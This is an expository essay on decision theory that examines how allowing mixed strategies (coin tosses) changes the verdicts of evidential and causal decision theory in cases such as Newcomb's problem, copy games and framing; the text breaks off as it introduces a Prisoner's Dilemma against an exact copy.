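# Decision-theoretic arguments that depend on whether options are pure actions or mixed strategies

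## Background: options, mixed strategies and two kinds of expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know how things will turn out. A particular decision theory ranks the options in a choice and permits those at the top. Philosophers test such theories on short invented cases by working out a theory's verdict, which is the set of options it permits, and arguing about whether that verdict is acceptable. These cases usually list only a few options, such as taking one box or two, or staying or leaving. An agent with a coin has further options, because it could let the coin decide. Including these options changes the verdicts of some theories in some cases, so a number of arguments in decision theory depend on which list of options their author had in mind.

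In the ordinary case the coin makes no difference, and the reasons for this are a useful place to start.

### The parts of a decision problem

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, builds the standard model from the example of a traveller choosing between two itineraries. The short trip has a tight connection, so even a slight delay on the first leg means a missed flight. The long trip can absorb a delay but wastes time in airports. If she takes the long trip, she will also check whether the short one ran on time, and she will be annoyed if it did and pleased if it did not.

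Her problem has two options (the itineraries) and two states of the world (delay or no delay). An option and a state together determine an outcome. The traveller assigns her own probability to each state and her own utility to each outcome. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can assign 10 to the best outcome, a short trip with no trouble, and 0 to the worst, a missed flight. Zollman puts the probability of a delay at 0.2 and leaves the other two utilities open. We will use 5 and 9 as examples.

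| | No delay (0.8) | Delay (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Long trip | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its state. For the long trip that is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. A traveller who maximizes expected utility books the short trip.

### Pure actions, mixed strategies and behavioural strategies

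The two rows of the table are pure actions, meaning that choosing one directly settles what the traveller does. Zollman then gives her a drawer full of coins, each with a known bias. She can pick a coin, toss it once, and book the short trip on heads and the long trip on tails. This is a mixed strategy, or mixture, which assigns probabilities to pure actions and leaves the selection to a chance device. Adding every such mixture to the original options gives the mixed extension of the problem, a term game theorists use in the same sense for games. The enlarged set still includes the pure actions, as mixtures that give one action a probability of 1.

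The chance device has to be independent of the states, because otherwise it would give the traveller information that she does not have in the model. If a coin landed heads exactly when there was going to be no delay, for example, she could follow it and get 10 when the first leg ran on time and 9 when it did not. Her expected utility would be 9.8, higher than for either row of the table. With a fair coin, the chance of heads is one half in both columns, so the mixture has its own row, with 7.5 under "no delay" and 4.5 under "delay".

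The traveller could also use a mixed strategy by letting a friend pick instead of tossing a coin, because Zollman's criterion is that the agent chooses to be less certain about her own action than she could be. Someone who has yet to think about tomorrow's lunch does not meet this criterion, since she is unsure what she will do only because she has not finished deciding.

When a plan covers several choices, an agent can randomize in two ways. She can toss one coin at the outset to select a complete plan, which is again a mixed strategy, or she can use an independent chance device at each choice, which is a behavioural strategy. Suppose a walker turns left or right at each of two junctions, and by the second she has forgotten which way she turned at the first. A single toss before she sets out could select "left both times" on heads and "right both times" on tails. No pair of independent tosses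 at the junctions has the same effect, because if both of those routes are possible, each coin can land either way, and "left, then right" is possible too.

This example depends on forgetting. According to Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, every mixed strategy in a game has an equivalent behavioural strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall. Two strategies are equivalent when they reach each point of the game with the same probabilities, and perfect recall means that players remember what they knew and what they chose at every earlier move. Nearly all of game theory assumes perfect recall, so the difference between mixed and behavioural strategies seldom shows. Foo and Schipper also point out that a player who has not yet conceived of an action cannot give it a probability in a mixed strategy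 at the outset, though she may be able to randomize over it later, once she has become aware of it.

### Two formulas for expected utility

In the traveller's table, each state has the same probability whichever option she chooses, because her booking has no bearing on the weather. In other decisions, the probability of a state depends on the option chosen. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Not studying is better whether she passes (utility 5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8), but it would be foolish to conclude that she should not study, since studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9.

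One remedy is to let the probabilities vary from row to row. This is the approach of evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965. With small differences of notation from the version in Armendt, the value of an option A is

V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s | A) is the probability of s conditional on the agent's choosing A, and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so EDT favours studying.

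A conditional probability measures evidence, however, and evidence can run where causation does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss has no influence on the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an option would bring about. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the value of an option is

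U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The probability P(K) is unconditional, so it is the same for every option.

For the student, three dependency hypotheses are enough: she would pass whatever she did, she would pass only if she studied, or she would fail whatever she did. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 fit the figures above. Studying is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT gives the same values, because here the correlation between studying and passing comes entirely from the effect of studying.

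Lewis's version also suits mixed strategies better than its predecessor. Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weighted each outcome by the probability of a conditional: if I were to choose A, this outcome would follow. But as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, there may be no fact about how a coin would land if someone tossed it. In his example, someone can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 on heads. The buyer would lose $99 or $100, but if it is indeterminate which, neither conditional is true and both have probability zero. The bet's expected utility is then zero, the same as that of declining it. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this problem because they can specify the chances that an option would give to various outcomes, and u(A, K) is then an average over those chances. Mixed strategies need a formula of this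 kind because they select an action by chance.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories recommend different choices is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

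| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money, and suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the forecast is right whichever way it chooses. Then:

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(two boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

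EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. If the predictor is equally accurate on both kinds of choice, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever that accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

For CDT, the relevant dependency hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it is not, since the agent can no longer affect which is true. If the first has probability q, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000q and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever the value of q.

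The main argument for one-boxing is that people who do it nearly always leave with $1 million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, since the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced and each passed up $1,000. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, no matter what was in it. Some causal theorists grant that it would be rational to prepare for the problem by becoming someone who one-boxes, but they hold that the act itself is still a mistake. Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice reports that philosophers have debated the problem for more than fifty years, with no consensus in sight.

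The table has two rows, both pure actions. The standard statement of the problem does not specify what the predictor does about an agent who tosses a coin, so that requires a further stipulation.

### Why a mixture can tie but not win

Go back to a problem like the traveller's, where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the option. Let a mixture m select each pure action aᵢ with probability mᵢ. The device is independent of the states, and the agent cares only about the outcome and not about the tossing, so in any given state the mixture is worth the average of its components there. Therefore

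EU(m) = Σₛ P(s) · [ Σᵢ mᵢ · u(aᵢ, s) ]

= Σᵢ mᵢ · [ Σₛ P(s) · u(aᵢ, s) ] = Σᵢ mᵢ · EU(aᵢ)

The second line only changes the order of the sums. The value of a mixture is therefore the probability-weighted average of the values of its components, a property called linearity in mixing. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a mixture never beats the best pure action, and it ties only if every action it might select is among the best.

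In the traveller's case, a coin that selects the short trip with probability p is worth 8p + 5.8(1 − p), or 5.8 + 2.2p. A fair coin is therefore worth 6.9. The value rises with p, so the best coin always lands heads, which amounts to choosing the short trip. The two trips would tie if the probability of delay were 5/14, about 0.36. Both trips and every coin would then be worth about 6.43.

The same proof works for CDT, with dependency hypotheses in place of states, as long as the probabilities P(K) stay fixed. For EDT, it requires the stronger condition that choosing an option is no evidence about the state. If the probabilities change with the option, linearity can fail.

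Where linearity holds, some familiar habits are hard to explain. Zollman observes that people who cannot decide go out of their way to flip a coin, and that they want a fair one. Yet a traveller who is exactly indifferent has no reason to prefer one coin to another, or any coin to none. Strictly speaking, the coin adds infinitely many equally good options rather than breaking the tie. Randomized medical trials raise a similar question for statisticians who follow expected utility. For each patient, the experimenter should assign the treatment that makes the trial more informative, and has a use for the coin only if the two assignments are equally informative.

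### Why game theory needs mixtures all the same

In matching pennies two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them together. Even wins both pennies if they match and Odd wins both if they do not. Even's gains are as follows, and Odd's are the reverse:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even: tails | −1 | +1 |

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of options, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only their own option. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure actions, because whatever the two players choose, one of them loses a penny and would have won one by turning their coin the other way.

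With mixtures there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability one half. If Even chose heads with some probability p above one half and Odd knew it, Odd would play tails every time and Even's expected gain would be 1 − 2p, a loss. If Even chooses heads with probability one half, Odd's expected gain is zero whatever Odd plays. The existence of an equilibrium generalizes to other finite games. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, considered games with any finite number of players and pure strategies, and took a player's payoff from mixed strategies to be its expectation, which makes it linear in each player's own probabilities. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Nash theorem (in game theory)*, states his theorem as the claim that the mixed extension of every finite game has an equilibrium.

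This is consistent with linearity. If Odd plays heads half the time, Even expects zero from heads, zero from tails and zero from every mixture of them, so tossing the coin is permissible for Even but never strictly better than picking a side. Mixtures are needed for an equilibrium because, if both players knew which pure choices they were going to make, one of them would want to switch. The *Game Theory* chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the theorem also assumes that randomizing does not itself raise or lower a player's utility. Its example is Rock–Paper–Scissors, whose only equilibrium has both players choosing each gesture with probability 1/3. If a player hated randomizing so much that they would rather lose, the game would have no equilibrium.

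## How an argument from the choice of options is built

The traveller's best choice stays the same when she gets her drawer of coins, because linearity holds in her problem. When linearity fails, adding mixed strategies can change a theory's verdict. A critic can use that change against the theory, or against an argument that relied on one of the two verdicts.

### The two-door game

Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, each with a left door and a right door. If you and the copy leave by different doors, you each receive 100. If you leave by the same door, you both receive nothing. Either of you can also stay out of the game and receive 30 for certain. A player who goes through a door while the other stays out gets nothing. The amounts are utilities.

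Because the copy is exact, learning your own choice tells you the copy's choice too. With pure actions only, the values under EDT are as follows:

| Your choice | The copy's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Stay out | Stay out | 30 |

EDT therefore recommends staying out. If mixed strategies are also options, you can toss a fair coin to pick a door, and the copy then tosses one as well. If the two coins are independent, they land differently half the time, so the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and EDT recommends it over staying out. A coin that selects left with probability p is worth 100 × 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. If you stay out with probability r and otherwise toss the fair coin, the value is 30r + 50(1 − r)², which is below 50 for every r above zero.

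Going left and going right are each worth 0, so linearity would make the toss worth 0 too. Linearity fails because choosing left is evidence that the copy goes left, while choosing to toss is evidence only that the copy tosses. The result also depends on the coins being independent. If they always land alike, you and the copy always take the same door, so the toss is worth 0 and EDT recommends staying out with either list of options.

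The online essay *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes nearly the same game, but without the option of staying out. Two copies each pick heads or tails, and each gains one unit of utility if they pick differently. If they randomize independently, each gets half a unit on average. The essay adds that identical copies in identical environments might get identical results from their random number generators, in which case they lose whatever they do.

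The word "superrational" comes from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners with the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. In his "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire invites twenty leading rational thinkers to reply by telegram. A reply wins a billion dollars if it is the only one, and otherwise nobody wins. If the only options are to send or not to send, reasoners who think alike all send or all refrain, so nobody wins. If they can also randomize, and each sends with probability p independently of the others, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. This is highest at p = 1/20, where it is about 0.38, so each participant's expected winnings are about $19 million.

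### The argument and its two uses

An argument from a change of this kind has four steps:

1. With option set A, the theory gives a certain verdict.
2. With option set B, the theory gives a conflicting verdict.
3. A and B describe the same situation.
4. A rational verdict does not depend on the choice of description.

If all four claims are true, the theory gives an irrational verdict under at least one of the descriptions.

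A theory's verdicts on a problem and on its mixed extension can differ without conflicting. The extension keeps the pure actions, so we can check whether those the theory permits in the original problem are still permissible. If a traveller is indifferent between her two trips, both remain permissible. In the two-door game, staying out is the only permissible option in the original problem but is impermissible in the extension.

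A critic could use the game to argue against EDT as a whole. The critic would say that an agent with a coin in her pocket is in the same situation whichever list of options a philosopher writes down, yet EDT recommends settling for 30 on one list and trying for 100 on the other. EDT's formula ranks the options on a list but does not determine which list to use.

The same change can also work in EDT's favour. Suppose someone argues that EDT is a bad theory because two copies who follow it settle for 30 each when they could do better. A defender can reply that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that only pure actions are available, and that with independent coins, copies who follow EDT would get an expected 50. This reply requires only that the agents could have tossed a coin, not the general principle that descriptions make no difference. Pascal's Wager, the argument that a chance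 of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, faces an objection of the same type.

In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal (2023) applies this method to a betting problem from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An experimenter picks one of two urns at random. One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people each draw a ball from the chosen urn and keep it hidden. Each person with a green ball then decides whether to accept a bet on behalf of the group, and the bet goes ahead only if they all accept.

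Neal considers a version in which the group wins $3 for every red ball and loses $1 for every green one. If everyone with a green ball accepts, the group gains $52 with the mostly red urn and loses $12 with the mostly green one, an average gain of $20. If everyone refuses, it gains nothing. But if each person accepts with probability p, the expected gain is

½ × 52p² − ½ × 12p¹⁸

because the bet needs two acceptances with the mostly red urn and eighteen with the mostly green one. The best p is about 0.9553, for a gain of $21.09. Occasional refusals cancel the losing bet much more often than the winning one. Neal concludes that the best strategy is incompatible with the idea that everyone should always act alike, as if they were exact copies. They can still all adopt the same mixture, though, so his calculation counts against an assumption about actions and leaves open a similar assumption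 about strategies.

### Ways to resist the argument

One can deny that the theory gives the verdict the critic attributes to it. Neal does this with Yudkowsky's original payoffs, where the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one. Before the draw, the expected value of everyone accepting is −$20, so the group should agree to refuse. Someone who then draws a green ball should be 90 per cent confident that the urn is the mostly green one. The bet now appears to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60, so standard decision theory seems to recommend breaking the agreement. Neal answers that accepting is worth $5.60 only if everyone else accepts, since any one person can block the bet. If each of the others accepts with probability p, accepting is worth 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p, which is zero when they all keep to the agreement (p = 0).

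The verdicts in the two-door game also depend on assumptions one could question. Suppose the copy is imperfect and goes through the same door as you with probability c and the other door otherwise. Each door is then worth 100(1 − c), so staying out is the best pure action only if c is above 0.7. If the two coins land differently with probability d, the toss is worth 100d and beats staying out only if d is above 0.3.

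Another response is to deny that A and B describe the same situation. In the discussion of Neal's essay, a critic objected that he had solved a different and more convenient problem. Yudkowsky had mentioned a possible rule that everyone loses $50 if the people with green balls give conflicting answers. At Neal's best p, eighteen people choosing independently would disagree about 56 per cent of the time, so this penalty would cancel the advantage of randomizing. Neal replied that the penalty was an optional addition to the basic problem.

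The critic also thought randomizing would be useless if a single acceptance were enough to trigger the bet. Another commenter showed that this was wrong. If each person accepts with a small probability, at least one acceptance is more likely among eighteen people than among two. With the original payoffs, the best probability is about 0.045, which gives an expected gain of about $1.09, compared with zero for always refusing and −$20 for always accepting. The critic conceded this but maintained that Neal had changed the problem.

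One can also deny that rational verdicts must be independent of the description. The literature on framing, which we discuss below, contains several defences of this position.

### New abilities, finer descriptions and new labels

Whether two option sets describe the same situation depends on how one differs from the other.

The larger set may give the agent a new ability. *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) includes the set of feasible actions in the definition of a decision problem. It distinguishes these from conceivable actions, since an agent may be able to think about a mixture that it cannot carry out. Whether a player has mixed strategies available or only pure ones depends on whether it can commit to a random device. On this definition, agents with and without an independent coin face different problems, so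 a theory can give them different verdicts without inconsistency.

Alternatively, you may have had the coin all along, and the larger set describes your abilities more finely. The short list of left, right and stay out is then ambiguous, because "left" could mean deciding outright to go left or going left for whatever reason. On the broader reading, going left is some evidence that your coin selected it, and in that case the copy had an even chance of going right. Let x be the probability that you tossed the coin, given that you went left. Going left is then worth 50x, which is more than 30 if x is above 0.6. The verdict on the short list would therefore depend on how often you toss coins.

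*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) counts partition invariance as a merit of EDT, meaning that an option's value does not depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Many versions of CDT, by contrast, need a particular division of the states. Partition invariance holds here too, since 50x is the average of 50 for going left by coin and 0 for going left outright. But this average can be below 30 even though tossing the coin is worth 50, so the verdict still depends on whether tossing the coin is listed as a separate option.

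Some finer distinctions between options should make no difference, such as the one between "left, starting with the left foot" and "left, starting with the right foot". Battigalli and colleagues call two actions "realization equivalent" if they have the same consequences in every state. An agent who cares only about consequences is indifferent between such actions, so we can merge them without loss.

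Finally, two descriptions may differ only in their labels. The *Identifiability Problem* essay compares its game, in which the copies must choose differently to win, with one in which they win by picking the same side of a penny. Copies always win the matching game because they always make the same choice. But swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the matching game into the original one. Classical game theory treats such relabelling as irrelevant. The essay concludes that superrational reasoning must treat options differently depending on their names, and accepts this as a correct result that should lower our expectations of rationality.

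One reply to the essay was that whether two games are equivalent depends on what a relabelling has to preserve. This seems right for EDT. Part of the matching game is that the copy's pick always has the same name as yours. If we swap the copy's labels, we have to change this so that its pick always has the opposite name, and EDT then gives each pick the same value as before. If we swap the labels in the payoffs but leave the correlation as it was, we get a different game. The essay's author objected that such a defence could excuse anything, including a theory whose advice in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots. But the correlation between the two picks enters EDT's formula as a probability, which is a reason to count it as part of the problem when applying EDT.

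### Checking the chance device

It helps to check whether the same randomizing device is available under both descriptions, when the agent tosses it, and who foresees or sees the result. An independent coin and a coin that always lands the same way as the copy's coin are different devices, even if each lands heads half the time.

Two plans can both be described as "toss a fair coin" and still differ in value because of when the toss happens. Timing can make as large a difference as independence. Suppose you toss the coin and then step into the machine that makes the copy. You and the copy remember the same result, so if you both follow it, you take the same door and get nothing. If you are copied first and each of you then tosses an independent coin, the toss is worth 50.

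Someone else may also respond to the result of the randomization. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who tosses a coin to decide faces a different problem depending on whether the predictor foresees only the toss or also how the coin will land.

It also matters how the agent views the result of the toss. Zollman points out that someone who strictly prefers a mixture to one of its components may want to toss again if the coin selects that component. This would be a serious problem in the Platonia dilemma. A participant whose device selects "don't send" goes from an expected $19 million to nothing, so a second toss would look attractive. But if all twenty tossed a second time in that event, each would send with probability 0.0975, and the chance of exactly one telegram would fall from 0.38 to 0.28. The mixture with probability 1/20 is available only to participants who will accept the result of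 a single toss. This temptation does not arise in the two-door game, because the door your coin selects is still worth 50 after the toss, as long as the copy follows its own coin.

### Contraction consistency

Economists have a standard requirement for choices from different option sets. Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen labelled condition alpha, is the requirement that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If C(A) stands for the options that a theory permits from the set A, and B is a larger set that includes A, then:

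If x is in C(B) and x is in A, then x is in C(A).

Under condition alpha, a diner who chooses soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still choose soup when the kitchen runs out of pie. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, cite Sen's result that choices fit a single preference relation between pairs of options if and only if they satisfy alpha and an expansion condition, gamma. Gamma requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined. They add that these conditions are highly problematic in social choice, where a group has to combine its members' preferences.

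EDT satisfies contraction consistency in the two-door game. It chooses the fair coin from the larger set, and the smaller set does not contain the coin, so the condition does not restrict the choice from the smaller set. A diner who prefers salad to soup but chooses pie once it is added is consistent in the same way. More generally, EDT gives each option a number and picks the option with the highest. If adding options does not change the existing numbers, the option with the highest number in the larger set also has the highest number in any smaller set that contains it.

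By contrast, it would be a violation if a theory chose staying out from the short list but chose going left outright once mixtures were available. Going left outright is on both lists, so the theory should have chosen it from the short list too. Before making this charge, a critic has to check that the option is the same on both lists. On the broad reading of "left", having a coin available can raise the value of going left, but only because the word then covers another way of doing it.

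A changed verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that EDT is inconsistent. To turn the two-door game into an objection to EDT, the critic must also claim that the coin was available all along and that the list of options without it was still an acceptable description of the problem.

### Description invariance in psychology

Psychologists have run experiments on a similar principle, description invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same judgments and choices. A framing effect violates this principle. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other offers a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The options are the same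 in both versions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report a slightly modified experiment in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, 71 per cent chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 55 per cent did when they were described in terms of deaths.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance rests on two hidden assumptions. One is that rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. But someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a more precise value in mind. If she takes the hat over $15 under one description and the $15 under another, neither choice is a mistake.

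The other assumption is that a description carries no relevant information beyond its literal content. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, and a doctor who says that 85 per cent of patients survive may be implying that this is a good rate. A listener can therefore reasonably learn different things from "85 per cent survive" and "15 per cent die", even though the two are logically equivalent.

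Kahneman and Tversky also claimed that people who show framing effects wish to be consistent, but they gave no data for this. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Frisch asked such people in a 1993 study whether the two versions of the disease problem should be treated alike. In one experiment 69 per cent said yes, and in another only 47 per cent did. In their own experiment on ground beef labels, McKenzie and colleagues presented arguments for and against invariance, and only 2 per cent of participants then changed their ratings. These figures weaken the claim that description invariance merely holds people to a standard they already accept, but they do not refute description invariance itself, because people can be wrong about what is rational.

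Other work gives descriptions a more basic role. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) treat the objects of choice as syntactic programs, instructions written in a formal language. States and outcomes are then part of the decision maker's own view of the problem, and the model can represent people who respond to framing. Representing such people does not show that they are rational. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational, because a person with conflicting values may need to look at a problem in several ways.

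These defences give EDT only limited help in the two-door game. Incomplete preferences cannot explain the change of verdict, because EDT assigns 30 to staying out and 50 to the toss, which leaves no gap in the ranking. The appeal to information works if you learn something new from the longer list, such as that you and the copy have independent coins. If you knew this from the start, your reason for tossing the coin was just as good before anyone added the toss to the list.

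## Predictors and copies that respond to the agent's probabilities

In the two-door game, EDT values a coin toss at 50 and choosing either door outright at 0. The coin toss would also be worth 0 if each door had the same value when the coin selected it, so going left because the coin selected it must be worth more than going left outright. EDT can prefer a mixture to every option in it only if at least one option is worth more when selected at random than when chosen outright.

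### The evidential value of a mixture

Let m be a mixture and let P(a | m) be the probability that its device selects the pure action a. EDT values the mixture at

V(m) = Σₐ P(a | m) · V(a and m)

where V(a and m) is the value the agent expects on learning both that it adopted m and that the device selected a. Write V(a) for the value of choosing a outright, with no device. V(m) is an average of the terms V(a and m), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It can exceed the largest V(a), but only if adopting m is itself evidence about the world that makes some V(a and m) higher than V(a).

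The traveller's coin gives no evidence about the weather, so the two quantities are equal for her. In the two-door game, V(left) is 0 but V(left and toss) is 50, because your toss is evidence that the copy tossed too.

If the agent faces a predictor instead of a copy, the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. A predictor of outcomes foresees the action the agent performs, even when a coin toss decides it. Leslie (1991) describes such a predictor in a version of Newcomb's problem where the chooser has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the prediction has matched his choice every time. Once he knows which boxes he took, he knows what the prediction was, and learning that he used a coin gives him no further information about it. V(a and m) therefore equals V(a), and a mixture cannot be worth more than its best component.

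A predictor of probabilities foresees which mixture the agent adopts but not the outcome of the chance device. Neal (2026) gives an example in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Half of the participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart, so it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone in the 0.2 group. Its forecasts are right for 80 per cent of the people who take one box and 80 per cent of those who take two.

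A participant who knew only this accuracy would value one-boxing at 800,000 and two-boxing at 201,000. But a participant who knows that she has settled on the 0.8 mixture can work out that the million is in the box. For her, V(one box and m) is 1,000,000 and V(two boxes and m) is 1,001,000, so the mixture is worth 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,200. Neal observes that this breaks a usual condition of Newcomb's problem, which is that, given her choice, nothing the participant knows should change how accurate she thinks the forecast is. For cases with randomizing, he suggests a weaker condition that constrains only her overall confidence that the forecast will be right.

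Whether a device is unpredictable depends partly on the predictor. In one of Neal's examples, you take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You are unlikely to know whether the sum is even before you add the digits, but a predictor who could simulate your thoughts in detail might.

### Newcomb's problem with a chance device

Suppose the predictor always foresees p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing with certainty is worth 1,000,000, and two-boxing with certainty 1,000. The value of a mixed strategy depends on the rule for filling the opaque box when p is strictly between 0 and 1, and authors have suggested several such rules.

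Neal reports that Nozick, in the first endnote of his 1969 paper, stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. The rule appears again in Nozick's response to readers' letters, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Under this rule, one-boxing with probability p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1, is worth only 1,000(1 − p), which is less than either pure action, and EDT one-boxes.

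Neal attributes another rule to Aaronson, whose predictor puts the million in the box with probability p. The agent always takes the opaque box, so she gets the million with probability p whatever her device selects, and she gets the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p:

V(m) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This rises with p, so EDT again one-boxes. The formula is also the weighted average of the two pure actions' values, even though V(a and m) differs from V(a) for both actions. With a fair coin, V(one box and m) is 500,000, half a million less than one-boxing outright, and V(two boxes and m) is 501,000, half a million more than two-boxing outright, so the differences cancel. Each mixture would have the same value with a predictor of outcomes as it has under Aaronson's rule, though for a different reason.

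Neal also mentions counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct when p is at least 1/2. We can turn this into a rule for the box, with a predictor that puts in the million when p is at least 1/2 and otherwise leaves the box empty. Then

V(m) = 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) if p ≥ 1/2

V(m) = 1,000(1 − p) if p < 1/2

An agent with p = 1/2 is certain to get the million and has a 50% chance of getting the extra $1,000, so the mixture has an expected value of $1,000,500. EDT prefers it to every other option, including one-boxing outright.

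| Rule for the opaque box | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty for anyone who randomizes | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | p = 1 |
| Full with probability p | 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000,000 | p = 1 |
| Full if p is at least 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,500 | 1,000,000 | p = 1/2 |

The advantage of mixing under the threshold rule is small compared with the million at stake. If the predictor misread a fair coin as favouring two-boxing more than once in 2,000 cases, but never misread someone who one-boxed outright, EDT would again recommend one-boxing outright.

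If the threshold changes slightly, so that p must be greater than 1/2, EDT no longer ranks any option highest. A coin with p = 0.51 is worth 1,000,490, one with p = 0.501 is worth 1,000,499, and for any coin above one half there is a better one slightly closer to it. The values approach 1,000,500 without reaching it. The online essay *Ordinary and unordinary decision theory* defines a rational act as one that maximizes expected utility, and notes that this definition is hard to apply when no maximum exists. The problem arises because every possible bias is available. If the biases were limited to whole percentages, the agent would take the coin with p = 0.51.

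CDT two-boxes under all of these rules, because the choice of p does not affect whether the million is already in the box, and a lower p only raises the chance of getting the extra $1,000.

Neal argues for an exception when the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts and such a simulation would be conscious. The participant then cannot tell whether she is real or simulated, so her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, and CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor therefore runs several, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

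A simplified model shows how several simulations can make mixing worthwhile for EDT. Suppose each simulated participant tosses its own coin with the same p, and the predictor goes by the majority. With one simulation, the box is full with probability p, which is Aaronson's rule. With three, the box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the mixture is worth

V(m) = 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p)

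Near p = 1, a single simulation that two-boxes does no harm because the other two outvote it. The best p is about 0.9998, but it gains only about eight cents over one-boxing with certainty. With 1,001 simulations, the best p is about 0.57 and the gain is roughly $425. As the number of simulations grows, the majority more reliably indicates whether p is above one half, and the problem approaches the threshold version.

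### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The threshold rule may look contrived, but EDT can also prefer a mixture in a much more familiar game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss a version where your opponent has the same source code as you and therefore the same policy. They note that exact copies are rare among humans but that people can duplicate the code of AI systems. Suppose your payoffs are as follows, with the copy's payoffs symmetrical:

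| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 10 | 1 |

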